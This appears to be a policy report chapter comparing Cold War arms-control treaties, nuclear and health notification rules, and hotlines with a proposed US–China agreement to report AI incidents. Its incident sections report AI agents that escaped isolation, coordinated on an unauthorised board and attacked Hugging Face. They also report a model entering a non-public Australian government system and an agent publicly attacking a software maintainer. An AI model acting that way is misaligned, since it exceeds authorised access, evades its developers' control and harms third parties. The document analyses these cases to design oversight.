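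Tests in the air and the sea were much easier to detect. Wind carries radioactive debris across borders, which is how the United States discovered the first Soviet test in 1949, and sound travels a long way through water. The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* reported the American position that outsiders could detect tests in the atmosphere and the ocean, but that the Soviet Union could conceal underground tests below five kilotons. Detection in space was less certain, and Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, remembered the military warning that the Soviet Union might test behind the moon. In October 1963 the United States launched its first satellites for detecting nuclear explosions in space. According to the agency, the 1963 treaty banned all the tests that the United States could detect by itself.

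### The Cuban crisis and the ten-day negotiation

In October 1962 American spy planes photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba. Kennedy ordered a naval blockade, and after nearly two weeks Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles in return for a promise not to invade the island and a secret promise to take American missiles out of Turkey. In their messages at the end of the crisis, the two leaders wrote of trying again on arms control. They had agreed to the hotline by June 1963 and the test ban by August.

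The Cuban missile crisis made Kennedy and Khrushchev more willing to agree on a test ban, but most of the text had been drafted before it. Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, had proposed a ban on atmospheric tests in September 1961, and Khrushchev had rejected it. In August 1962, two months before the crisis, they offered a ban covering the air, space and the sea as an alternative to a full ban. According to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, the Soviet Union accepted this draft in July 1963 except for two clauses. The Americans dropped the one that would have allowed peaceful nuclear explosions, and the Soviet side accepted the one on withdrawal.

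The talks in Moscow ran from 15 to 25 July. On the first day Khrushchev withdrew the offer of inspections, and the Western negotiators turned to the partial ban. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19, after Kennedy won over the military chiefs by promising vigorous underground testing and more money for the weapons laboratories.

### Testing and warheads after 1963

The treaty reduced fallout, which was what the public most wanted. The largest testers stopped testing above ground, though France continued until 1974 and China until 1980. By the criteria used for judging success, the treaty changed behaviour and reduced one real danger.

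The treaty did much less to slow the arms race. The superpowers kept testing underground for about three more decades, and about three-quarters of the 2,000 or so nuclear tests were underground. The National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, judges that the treaty helped both superpowers develop weapons by making underground tests routine. McNamara had told the Senate that the ban might increase the American lead, because the United States was better at underground testing. By the usual estimates, the two countries had about 30,000 warheads between them in 1963 and more than 60,000 in the mid-1980s. Robichaud counts 57,000 still in place when the Cold War ended.

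The treaty may have slowed the spread of nuclear weapons a little. Richard Rhodes, a historian quoted by the Nuclear Museum, argues that it made tests much more expensive for newcomers. China, which had not signed, tested its first bomb in October 1964.

Kimball and Boese add that the treaty weakened public pressure for a complete ban by removing the most visible part of the arms race. The Western negotiators had told Khrushchev that they accepted the partial ban "as a first step towards the comprehensive agreement", according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*. The comprehensive agreement came 33 years later, in 1996, and has never entered into force.

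### Whether the small steps led to the large ones

The case that early agreements built momentum for later ones is strongest in the 1960s. Before the end of 1963, American and Soviet officials were working out how to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit, which led to the Outer Space Treaty. In December 1962, the American Secretary of State, Dean Rusk, sounded out allies about a ban on transferring nuclear weapons, which eventually led to the NPT. But Rusk began before the test ban existed, and the test-ban talks overshadowed his idea for a while. The test ban and the NPT look more like parallel responses to the same fears than like one leading to the other.

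The governments also failed to take an obvious next step. In 1964 most of the non-aligned states at the Geneva disarmament talks favoured banning underground tests large enough for seismographs to identify from abroad, with no inspectors. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency drafted its own version in 1965. The military chiefs opposed it because they thought the Soviet Union was ahead in large weapons and would catch up through small tests. The superpowers did not sign such a treaty until 1974, and its limit was much higher.

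The timing is also evidence against the idea that each agreement led to the next. By 1972 the two countries had more agreements behind them than ever before, yet they took another 15 years to conclude a new limit on offensive missiles that both would ratify. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, the US Senate never voted on SALT II. If earlier agreements had been the main cause of later ones, they should have done more to keep the process going through a difficult decade.

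Other causes explain the agreements of 1972 better. By then satellites, which first photographed Soviet territory in 1960, had made missile silos easy to count. The two sides had also become roughly equal. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union was far behind, so a freeze would have locked in its inferiority. Moscow turned down President Johnson's proposals for talks until late in his term, when its missile force was growing quickly. The 1972 freeze allowed it 1,618 land-based launchers against about 1,050 for the United States. The United States led in warheads and wanted to stop the Soviet build-up.

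Détente, the easing of tension around 1970, also had its own causes. Cameron (2020) argues in *What History Can Teach* that the superpowers used arms control to contain challenges to their dominance of world politics. In his account, the test ban was partly a bargain about Germany. The Soviet Union feared a West German bomb, which would be hard to build without open-air tests. In exchange for the ban, Moscow would leave West Berlin alone. He attributes SALT I partly to American politics, since Congress had grown tired of military spending during the Vietnam War and President Nixon needed a success before an election.

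The INF Treaty came after the Soviet Union had deployed new SS-20 missiles aimed at Europe and the NATO allies had decided, in 1979, to deploy their own while offering talks. The most important change was probably Mikhail Gorbachev's willingness to admit inspectors in 1987, 24 years after Khrushchev had refused to allow even one.

Cameron partly supports the advocates of small steps. He thinks the treaties grew from years of patient dialogue in which each side learned what the other feared, and he recommends the same approach for today's rivals. This is a good reason to keep talking, but not to expect a modest treaty to turn into a demanding one. Rivals reached the large agreements when they could see each other's weapons and neither expected to be left behind, and earlier agreements did little to create those conditions.

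### Agreements that came out of order

The Antarctic Treaty is the simplest evidence that arms control did not have to proceed in a fixed order. Twelve states, including both superpowers, signed it in December 1959 after a year of joint research on the continent. It gave the original parties the right to send observers to any station at any time. This was more than three years before the hotline, and the Soviet Union was still disputing inspections on its own territory. Neither superpower kept weapons in Antarctica, so an observer could learn very little that would help in a war.

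At the opening session of the Washington naval conference in 1921, the American Secretary of State proposed that the powers scrap large numbers of warships. They signed limits on battleships less than three months later, without any earlier hotline or incident agreement.

Even the Cold War sequence often ran from large to small. The hotline and the test ban came less than seven weeks apart, too close for the first to have built much trust for the second. The partial ban was what remained of a plan to ban all tests. In October 1986, at Reykjavik, Gorbachev and President Reagan discussed eliminating nuclear weapons entirely, but the talks broke down over American missile defence. They signed the INF Treaty 14 months later. There were small beginnings as well. In 1985 the two men had declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive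 Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* (2026) credits that statement with preparing the ground for later treaties. But an ambitious proposal that fails can also show negotiators which part of it the other side will accept.

### Which agreements have lapsed

All the treaties that limited the number of American and Russian nuclear missiles have ended. The United States left the INF Treaty in 2019, after accusing Russia of breaking it with a new missile. START II, signed in 1993, never took effect, and New START replaced a short 2002 treaty in 2011.

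New START allowed each country 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and up to 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The treaty expired in February 2026. Moscow had offered to keep to the treaty's limits for another year, but President Trump did not respond, according to Gulf Today's *Xi and Putin condemn America's irresponsible N-policy at summit* (2026). The expiry left the two largest arsenals without a legal cap for the first time in more than half a century, according to the Associated Press' *Trump raised a potential nuclear deal between the U.S., Russia and China* (2026).

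Nobody has agreed on a replacement. *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (2026) reported the Kremlin spokesman's complaint in late September that talks should have begun "yesterday". Trump wants China to join a new treaty, but China objects that its arsenal is far smaller. When Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen in November, they repeated the declaration of 1985, which had preceded a treaty, and promised to talk about nuclear risks, but they set no timetable.

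The modest agreements have lasted longer. The Antarctic, test ban and space treaties are between 59 and 67 years old, while the ABM and INF treaties each lasted about 30 years and START I and New START about 15. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the START treaties had expiry dates and the bilateral treaties were exposed to changes in the arsenals of countries outside them. A treaty can also last because its parties overlook small breaches. After 1963, underground tests sometimes leaked radioactive gas across borders, and the National Security Archive (2013) found that an informal understanding spared both superpowers public criticism for these leaks.

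The NPT is the important exception, because it has lasted 58 years even though it requires most of its members to forgo nuclear weapons. In return, the nuclear powers promised access to peaceful nuclear technology and negotiations on disarmament "in good faith". Cameron points out that both promises were weak, because the treaty let its members continue civil nuclear projects with countries outside it and required the nuclear powers to pursue disarmament measures but not to conclude any. Non-nuclear states accepted this because each was safer if its neighbours also went without the bomb. American and Soviet protection of their allies also helped. A demanding agreement can last if most parties would be worse off if everyone abandoned it.

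A treaty that lasts longer does not necessarily achieve more. Trump confirmed plans in November 2025 to resume nuclear testing, according to UNN's *Trump announced a possible nuclear disarmament plan*. The test ban has lasted 63 years, but it would not forbid him from ordering an underground explosion.

### What a sequence of decades implies for AI

If the United States and China followed the Cold War timetable from September 2026, when they announced their incident channel, they would agree on their first numerical limits in about 2035 and their first inspected reductions in about 2051. Companies release new frontier models every few months, with clear gains on tests from one generation to the next, so they would release dozens of generations before then.

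Robichaud advises people who worry about AI not to despair if the first rules are weak. The rules against the spread of nuclear weapons took three decades to become strong, and shocks such as India's 1974 nuclear test pushed governments to strengthen them. The history is fair, but the advice depends on the early shocks being survivable and the technology changing slowly enough for the rules to keep up. Bomb fuel was made of the same materials in 1991 as in 1945, but a rule that describes today's AI systems could be out of date in two years.

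SALT I froze the number of missile launchers for five years, and both sides responded by putting more warheads on each missile. A five-year cap on the computing power used to train an AI model could go wrong faster, because nuclear technology moved slowly, while AI developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same chips. Governments would need to revise the cap often, or limit something that matters however efficient the software becomes.

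The test ban's effect on public opinion may be a closer parallel. If Washington and Beijing agreed to bar companies from releasing models able to design a dangerous virus, but let them keep building such models for their own use, the public would see fewer frightening products and pressure for stronger rules would fall. Companies would continue the work in private, with a higher chance of a leak or theft as the models improved.

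The Cold War intervals need not recur, because much of the delay came from waiting for satellites, for Soviet forces to catch up and for a leader in Moscow who would accept inspectors. Once these conditions were met, drafting could be quick, as it was in July 1963. Governments can shorten the wait by working on detection before they have an agreement to verify. Within two years, for example, seismologists cut the number of inspections that American officials thought they needed from seven to three.

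States can also take reciprocal steps without a treaty. Eoin McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, recommends this for AI, drawing on a Cold War idea in which one side makes a limited concession and waits for the other to match it. Kennedy took a similar step in June 1963, when he promised not to test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states held back. But such steps can fail, and the collapse of the 1958 testing moratorium made Washington refuse any similar arrangement for underground tests.

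The two test-ban offers of August 1962 may be the most useful precedent for a government drafting an AI agreement. Kennedy and Macmillan proposed the full ban they wanted alongside a narrower one that each side could check from outside the other's territory. The narrower text was ready when the Cuban crisis changed Khrushchev's mind. Washington or Beijing could likewise propose inspected limits on AI training alongside a simpler limit on the largest data centres, which Robichaud thinks outsiders can locate and observe. If the rival refused the inspected limits, the two sides could still discuss a measure that goes further than a hotline.

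## Drafting an agreement to report AI incidents across borders

The incident channel that the United States and China announced in September 2026 is the beginning of a notification agreement. To complete it, drafters would have to settle eight things: which events it covers, how serious an event must be before a state has to report it (the notification threshold), who reports, to whom, how fast, with what content, under what confidentiality, and what happens if a state fails to report. Governments have settled all eight before, in treaties on nuclear accidents and disease outbreaks, and both treaties are old enough to have a track record.

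### The terms of two reporting treaties

Countries adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident in September 1986, after the Soviet Union did not disclose the Chernobyl accident until Swedish instruments had detected the fallout. Members of the World Health Organization (WHO) rewrote the International Health Regulations in 2005, after the SARS epidemic. The regulations bind 196 countries to report dangerous outbreaks to the WHO.

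| Choice | Nuclear convention (1986) | Health regulations (2005) |
|---|---|---|
| Events | Accidents at reactors, fuel plants and waste sites, in transport, and with radioactive materials in industry, medicine or space | Any event that may cause disease, whatever its origin |
| Threshold | Radioactive material has crossed or may cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance for another State" | One of four listed diseases, or "yes" to two of four questions |
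| Who reports | The state responsible for the facility or activity | The state where the event happens, through a national office that is always on call |
| To whom | States that may be affected, and the IAEA | The WHO |
| How fast | "Forthwith" | Within 24 hours of assessing the event |
| Content | Time, place and nature at once, then the cause, the release, the weather, measurements and protective steps | Cases, deaths, laboratory results, the source of the risk and the steps taken |
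| Confidentiality | Others may use the information freely unless the state gives it in confidence | The WHO generally keeps it from other states until it declares an emergency or confirms spread across borders |
| Silence | Talks, then arbitration or the International Court of Justice, which states can opt out of | No penalty, but the WHO can use other sources and ask for an answer within 24 hours |

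The nuclear threshold requires officials in the state that has just had the accident to make a hard judgement, with little information, about whether the release could matter for safety abroad. The convention also covers only some military accidents. Its list includes "any nuclear reactor wherever located", which covers a submarine's reactor, but leaves out nuclear weapons. A state "may" notify others of accidents outside the list, and the five recognised nuclear powers have declared that they would do so for accidents involving their weapons.

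The health regulations replace most of this judgement with a flow chart, called a decision instrument. Countries must report even a single case of smallpox, polio from the wild virus, a new subtype of human influenza or SARS. For anything else, officials ask whether the impact is serious, whether the event is unusual or unexpected, whether it could spread internationally, and whether other countries might restrict travel or trade because of it. Two "yes" answers require a report. If a hospital finds six unexplained cases of severe pneumonia among workers at one market, the country must report them before anyone knows the cause or whether the illness spreads, because the event is both serious and unusual. If only one answer is "yes", officials can still consult the WHO in confidence.

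### How states have behaved under them

States do report when they can't hide an accident or gain little by hiding it. Japan told the IAEA about the emergency at Fukushima on the day of the earthquake in March 2011. In April 2009 the United States told the WHO about its first two cases of a new swine flu. The well-known failures to report are a biased sample, but they show where the wording of each agreement is weak.

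In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal that forms in nuclear fuel. Scientists traced it back along the winds to the southern Urals, where Russia's Mayak reprocessing plant is located. Russia denied that there had been an accident, and no state has admitted to the release. The convention's threshold depends on the danger abroad, however severe the accident is at the plant. The amounts that reached the rest of Europe were too small to harm anyone, so even a state that admitted to the release could have argued that the convention did not apply.

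On 8 August 2019 an explosion at a Russian naval test site near the village of Nyonoksa, on the White Sea, killed at least five nuclear specialists. Russia's defence ministry reported normal radiation, but the nearby city of Severodvinsk recorded a brief spike. American officials blamed a nuclear-powered cruise missile. A few days later several Russian stations in the monitoring network for nuclear tests stopped sending data, and Moscow pointed out that sending it was voluntary. The missile's engine was arguably a reactor and so fell under the convention, but the duty to notify applied only if the accident also posed a safety risk to another country. Russia could therefore stay silent without clearly breaking the convention.

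The health regulations had tighter rules by the time COVID-19 appeared, but China still reported late. On 30 December 2019 a laboratory report mistook the virus in a Wuhan patient for the closely related SARS virus. SARS is on the list of diseases that countries must always report. The WHO learned of the outbreak the next day from a notice on the city health commission's website, and on 1 January it asked China for information. The regulations require a first reply within 24 hours, but China replied on 3 January, reporting 44 cases. Chinese officials did not confirm that the virus spread between people until 20 January.

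The International Health Regulations require countries to notify the WHO within 24 hours, but the deadline runs from when officials finish assessing the event. Officials have 48 hours for an urgent assessment, and outsiders can't tell when it began. An AI agreement could easily copy this gap. The WHO's right to follow up reports from other sources worked better than the duty to notify, because the WHO got an answer within days when it used that right.

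States also have reason to fear the consequences of reporting. South Africa announced the Omicron variant in November 2021, and within days dozens of countries had restricted travel from southern Africa. The regulations discourage such restrictions but can't stop them. An AI company that reported an escaped model could lose customers, and its government could face new trade barriers.

In two of these cases evidence crossed the border anyway, by wind or over the internet. An escaped AI agent may leave only log entries that look like an ordinary hacker's, so an AI agreement has to rely more on the company that runs the agent.

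### Laws that make AI companies report

Several governments have written reporting rules for AI companies.

| Rule | Reports go to | Events | Deadline | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | National regulators | Death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for infrastructure | Adopted, but the duties for the "high-risk" systems it covers start in December 2027 at the earliest |
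| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | The EU's AI Office | Similar harms from the most capable models, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days, with 5 for a breach | Voluntary, as a way to meet a legal duty already in force |
| California's SB 53 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | "Critical safety incidents" with frontier models | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | In force since January 2026 |
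| New York's RAISE Act | A new state office | Largely as in California | 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| OECD common reporting framework | Nobody in particular | Any AI incident or hazard | None | Voluntary form with 29 fields, 7 of them compulsory |

Under these rules, companies report to a regulator in their own country. The rules do not oblige the United States and China to tell each other anything. The framework of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, could give governments a common reporting form, but China is not a member.

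The most detailed criticism of the American and European laws comes from Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*. Their first objection is that both laws mostly require reports only after harm has occurred. In California, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training, which a thief could use to run a copy) counts as an incident only if harm follows. A developer would see the theft but probably not what the thief did next. The one exception they find is California's clause on a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, which requires no confirmed harm.

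The thresholds are also hard to use. California's definition of a catastrophe requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A breach that affected 10,000 people and distressed many of them would fall far below it. Under the EU's phrase about fundamental rights, a company would have to work out which of its many legal obligations counted before it could tell whether it had to report. Gomez and colleagues prefer the EU's rules on computer failures in finance, which use several moderate limits, such as more than 100,000 affected clients, more than 24 hours of disruption or effects in two member states. Under those rules, banks must also add together failures that share a cause.

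### Eight criteria for alerting other countries

Gomez and colleagues drew up a test for when an AI incident should be reported across borders. They started with 27 possible factors from AI law, incident databases and the rules of other industries, and reduced them to eight criteria, which an assessor applies in order.

| Criterion | What the assessor asks |
|---|---|
| 1. Cause | Did AI contribute to the event, and with what confidence? |
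| 2. Scope | Does the law exclude this field, as it often does military uses? |
| 3. Immediate escalation | Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did weights leak, or did the developer lose control? |
| 4. Pattern | Does the event share a root cause with earlier ones, so that they belong together? |
| 5. Harm | Which kind of harm occurred, and did it reach level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale? |
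| 6. Spread | Does containing it require several countries? |
| 7. Irreversibility | Does permanent damage in one country affect others? |
| 8. Near miss | Did a narrow escape reveal a fault that other systems or countries share? |

The assessor marks an incident "escalate", meaning countries should coordinate a response, if it meets the third criterion, whether or not anyone has been harmed, or if it causes severe harm that spreads across borders. The assessor marks a revealing near miss, or an event with lesser harm that matters abroad, "alert", meaning countries should share information, and discards everything else.

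The team then applied the criteria to ten documented incidents.

| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate (5) | A Chinese-linked group's use of Anthropic's Claude for cyber-espionage; mass production of sexualised deepfakes with the Grok chatbot; psychological harm to chatbot users; a Russian military intelligence influence campaign; the seeding of AI training data with Russian propaganda |
| Alert (2) | An exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents; an AI coding agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work |
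| Discard (3) | An alleged ricin plot in India; Israeli military targeting systems; OpenAI's alleged failure to warn police about a user who later carried out a school shooting |

The criteria worked best for sudden, severe events in which AI had a clear part, and less well for harm that builds up. At its peak Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour, but a single image scored only 2 or 3 for severity. The fourth criterion allowed the assessors to treat the images as one case. The results are a little inconsistent, though. Gomez and colleagues report that grouping got the deepfakes and the psychological harm past the severity test, but also that neither reached level 4 in any single category of harm. Both scored 3 in several categories, and the method has no rule for combining those scores, so other assessors could have issued an alert instead.

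Continuing harm is the hardest kind to fit into an incident-reporting agreement. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of its weekly users, around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. This harm has no single date, so a rule built around events will apply to it either never or every day. The proposed remedy is to measure a normal level and report unusual changes, as banks do with fraud losses. Companies would have to agree on what to count, and they currently use different categories.

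The discarded cases are more worrying for an agreement between rivals. The ricin plot failed the first criterion because nobody had confirmed that AI played a part, but officials would especially want an early warning of a possible biological or chemical attack. The military exclusion ruled out the targeting systems. In the espionage case, a useful alert would go to the victims, and the United States has little reason to send it to China, whose hackers were the suspects. Like the nuclear convention, a reporting agreement suits accidents, and states will deal with deliberate attacks by other means.

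Ten incidents the team chose itself can reveal gaps in a set of rules, but they can't show how many real incidents the rules would miss. The more general finding is that, for most incidents, only the developer sees the early signs, and it has the least reason to report them. Gomez and Machado add in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, however, that some influence campaigns left no trace in any developer's systems and came to light only through intelligence agencies and journalists.

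### Two incidents from 2026

Two incidents involving OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on computers by themselves, show how much depends on the wording.

From 11 to 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers around the world. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated separately. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about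 700 had joined the attack.

In the other incident, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service on 18 June, during internal training and evaluation. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached records tied to individual patients, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The Australian government learned of the incident on 10 September, 84 days after it happened.

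The table applies each threshold to both incidents. The health and nuclear tests don't cover AI, so those rows use adapted versions. The Hugging Face deadlines run from 20 July. The Medicare deadlines assume that OpenAI noticed the access on the day it happened.

| Threshold | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear convention, adapted | Doubtful, since both companies are American. If users abroad were at risk, tell their governments at once | Tell Australia at once, if entering a government system is "significant" |
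| Health regulations, adapted | Serious and unusual: report by 21 July | Unusual and across a border: report by 19 June |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Nothing, since it covers high-risk products | Nothing |
| EU code of practice | By 25 July, if the breach counts as serious | By 23 June on the same condition, and to Brussels |
| California's SB 53 | By 4 August, but only if the clause on deceiving the developer applies | Probably nothing |
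| New York's RAISE Act, had it been in force | By 23 July, on much the same condition | Probably nothing |
| Gomez and colleagues' criteria | Escalate at once for loss of control | Escalate at once if OpenAI had lost control, otherwise alert |

The California clause requires evidence that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased. It also excludes deception that arises in an evaluation designed to elicit it, a sensible exception that can cause trouble. OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking, so a lawyer could argue either way about whether the clause covers the incident. It is unclear how far the EU code applies to unreleased models.

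Even the strictest legal deadline in the table would not have helped Australia, because none of the four laws and codes requires a report to the Australian government. The adapted health rule would have cut the wait from 84 days to one, but this depends on the assumption about when OpenAI noticed the access. If OpenAI found it only in early September, a prompt report then would have met every deadline in the table. Deadlines that run from discovery give the most time to the company with the worst monitoring, so a reporting agreement needs to require companies to monitor their agents.

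China does not appear in the table. As far as anyone has reported, neither incident touched a Chinese system, so a US–China agreement to notify "affected states" would not have required notifying China of either one. China would have been notified only under a rule that covers near misses.

### The US–China incident channel

Kelly and colleagues describe how American officials announced plans for an incident line before Xi's September visit to Washington. The two governments then published nearly identical sentences, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets side by side. The White House reported that the two countries had set up a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and had agreed to establish "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". China's State Council used the same terms but wrote "AI" instead of "SI".

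The difference in names may not matter, but a treaty lawyer would want a definition, because a reader could take the American phrase to mean only the most advanced systems.

Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, gave the fullest description of the channel before the Shenzhen summit, saying that either government should be able to quickly notify the other of a serious incident involving its own models. As of 17 November, EconoTimes found nothing public about who would staff the channel, what would qualify as an incident or what either side should do after an alert. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times, asked whether an incident meant a stolen model, an intrusion or a market crash, and "who sits at each end".

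The November talks produced no visible answer to him. Trump announced on 20 November that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that he gave no details of what they would look like or when the two sides would negotiate them. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) carried the Chinese account, in which Xi called for more communication and coordination against AI's safety risks. In early December the channel was still only a promise, with no published threshold, deadline or form.

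There is a good case for finishing the agreement. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Christopher LaRoche imagined an incident like OpenAI's in which agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, and doubted that either government could assure the other that it was not attacking. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, thinks that an arms control treaty is very unlikely for now but that limited exchanges of technical information are a feasible start. A reporting channel would change little about how companies build models, but it could stop an accident from turning into a confrontation.

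### What the missing text could contain

Drafters could start with a short list of events that always require a report, like the four diseases. Gomez and colleagues' third criterion offers three candidates. Neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to tell its rival about two of them, the theft of its best model's weights and a model giving away a usable weapon design. Either is more likely to report the third, loss of control, because a government whose AI agents have strayed into the other's networks benefits from explaining quickly. A first agreement is most likely to work if it begins with loss of control.

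The threshold for that event can be low and factual. A report would be due when an AI agent has entered a computer system in the other country without permission, or has escaped its developer's control and could do so. Nobody needs to show harm. For other events, drafters could borrow the method of asking a few questions and requiring a report if two answers are "yes". A low threshold could produce too many trivial reports, because companies run enormous numbers of agents. Governments could review the threshold after a year and raise it if officials were receiving more reports than they could handle, which is easier than lowering a threshold that has never required a report.

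Military accidents need their own clause, because armed forces will probably refuse a duty to report. Al Bayan's *خطأ خوارزمي قد يشعل حرباً*, citing an article in The National Interest, reports that on 26 September American forces prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East before senior officials found a mistake in the intelligence. A report produced with the help of AI had wrongly stated that the ship was carrying material for nuclear weapons. This account is second-hand, but if it is right, the laws and criteria above would probably miss the type of event most likely to start a fight. The nuclear convention handled military accidents with a voluntary clause and public declarations from the nuclear powers. Nyonoksa showed how weak this arrangement is, but a similar clause for AI would still give a worried government a recognised way to explain itself.

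Governments would do the reporting, but they depend on companies for the facts. Private firms built more than 90% of the leading models in 2025, according to the same article. California's reports go to a state emergency office, so Washington needs its own reporting channel. The voluntary accord that AI companies signed with the White House in September is a partial substitute. According to *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), a report from the Singapore broadcaster CNA, the signatories agreed on 3 December to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by the end of the year, and to announce controls to stop models entering systems "in unexpected ways". Those controls would help companies notice incidents, but the announced milestones don't include a duty to tell the government.

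The report should go directly to any state whose systems the agent has entered, and to the partner government. The IAEA and the WHO also pass warnings on to all other countries, which would have helped Australia. Washington opposes new AI oversight bodies, so the practical choice for now is a contact office in each capital, staffed at all hours.

The reporting deadlines have to allow for incidents whose cause is not yet known. OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to connect it to its own agents. A workable rule might give a company 24 hours from first suspicion to tell its government, and the government another 24 hours to notify other governments, even if the cause is still unknown. The victim will often know about an attack first, as Hugging Face did, so the agreement should also let a government ask another whether an AI system from its country was responsible, and receive a first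 answer within a day. The precedent is the WHO's power to ask China about the outbreak in Wuhan, which did more than China's duty to notify.

The first message would need to include only when the event started, which systems the agent entered, whether it is still running, and how the other side can recognise and block it. Details of the cause and the repair could follow. Neither government would have to describe how the model works.

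Confidentiality is harder than in the nuclear case, since a description of how an AI agent escaped is also a guide for a hostile intelligence service. Drafters could require a state to report that an incident happened but let it withhold the method until it has fixed the fault. They could also bar the recipient from publishing a notice or using it as grounds for sanctions, much as aviation investigators study near misses without assigning blame. Neither government could be sure that the other would respect these limits, and the South African case suggests that pressure to react can be strong.

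No treaty here effectively punishes states for failing to report, and a US–China agreement is unlikely to do better, but it could still give both governments a reason to report. Each could agree to treat an intrusion as an accident, at least at first, if the other reports it within the deadline and helps to stop it. A government that failed to report would lose this protection, and the other could respond as it would to an attack. A state might abuse the rule by reporting a deliberate intrusion as an accident, but that excuse would work once or twice at most, and the state would have to help shut down its own operation.

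## Setting up hotlines and other confidence-building measures

A report of an accident helps only if the other government reads it in time and believes it. Armed forces have dealt with this problem for decades, and several of the confidence-building measures that the United States and the Soviet Union adopted during the Cold War are still in use. These measures give a commander who sees something alarming, such as a missile launch or an approaching warship, a quick way to learn that it isn't an attack.

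A notice of a missile test is useful because the receiver can check it. An attacker could falsely claim to be running a test, but the notice gives the launch area and the stretch of ocean where the missile should land, and radar shows within minutes whether it is heading there. The two governments therefore don't need to trust each other much. Both do need to fear accidents, because a government that expects to gain from a scare has no reason to calm it.

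### The Moscow–Washington hotline

The United States and the Soviet Union set up the hotline in June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, when some messages between the leaders had taken hours to arrive. It began as a telegraph cable with a backup radio circuit, not as a telephone line. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) explains that text gave leaders time to read carefully before they answered. Each side wrote in its own language, and the receiver translated. Each side also delivered the coding tapes for its messages through its embassy in the other capital, so an intruder on the line could not have forged a readable message. Operators tested the line every hour, often with passages from literature.

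According to *Hot Line Agreements*, a history from the Federation of American Scientists, a 1971 agreement added two satellite circuits to the hotline, one on an American-backed system and one on a Soviet system. They did not start working until January 1978. A 1984 agreement added fax machines, which let leaders send maps and charts starting in 1986.

The United States used the hotline during the Arab–Israeli war of 1967 to explain the movements of its fleet in the Mediterranean. When Israeli forces attacked the American ship Liberty by mistake, President Johnson told Moscow that the American aircraft heading there were going to help the ship. Soviet crews tracking the aircraft could check the planes' course against the message. The two governments used the line again in the 1973 war. But when the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, threatened to send troops to Egypt, his message and the American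 reply went through the Soviet ambassador in Washington.

Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defence secretary, called the hotline "invaluable in major crises", but his department ran the American end, and we can't know how the 1967 crisis would have gone without the line. *Call Me, Maybe?*, a survey of research on hotlines, found little empirical evidence about whether they work. The case for them rests mostly on their low cost and a few episodes like the Liberty incident.

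### Notices of accidents and missile launches

The Accident Measures Agreement of 1971 required each superpower to tell the other immediately about an accidental or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon. Each also had to report unidentified objects detected by its missile warning systems, or interference with those systems, if this could create a risk of nuclear war. They also had to give notice before launching any missile beyond their own territory in the other's direction.

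In 1983 a working group in the US Congress proposed "crisis control centres", and in 1987 the US and Soviet governments agreed to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres in Washington and Moscow. The centres, staffed by translators and technical experts, pass on the notices that various agreements require, while the hotline carries messages between leaders. Under a 1988 agreement, each side gives at least 24 hours' notice of the date, launch area and impact area of any long-range missile test.

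*Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Pacific Forum, a research institute in Hawaii, found no reported disruption of these launch notices since 1988. The notices continued after Russia suspended New START in 2023, and apparently after the treaty expired in February 2026. Most compliance information is confidential, so the main evidence is that neither side has accused the other of stopping. In November 2024 Russia notified Washington before firing its new Oreshnik missile at Ukraine, although the 1988 agreement covers only longer-range missiles.

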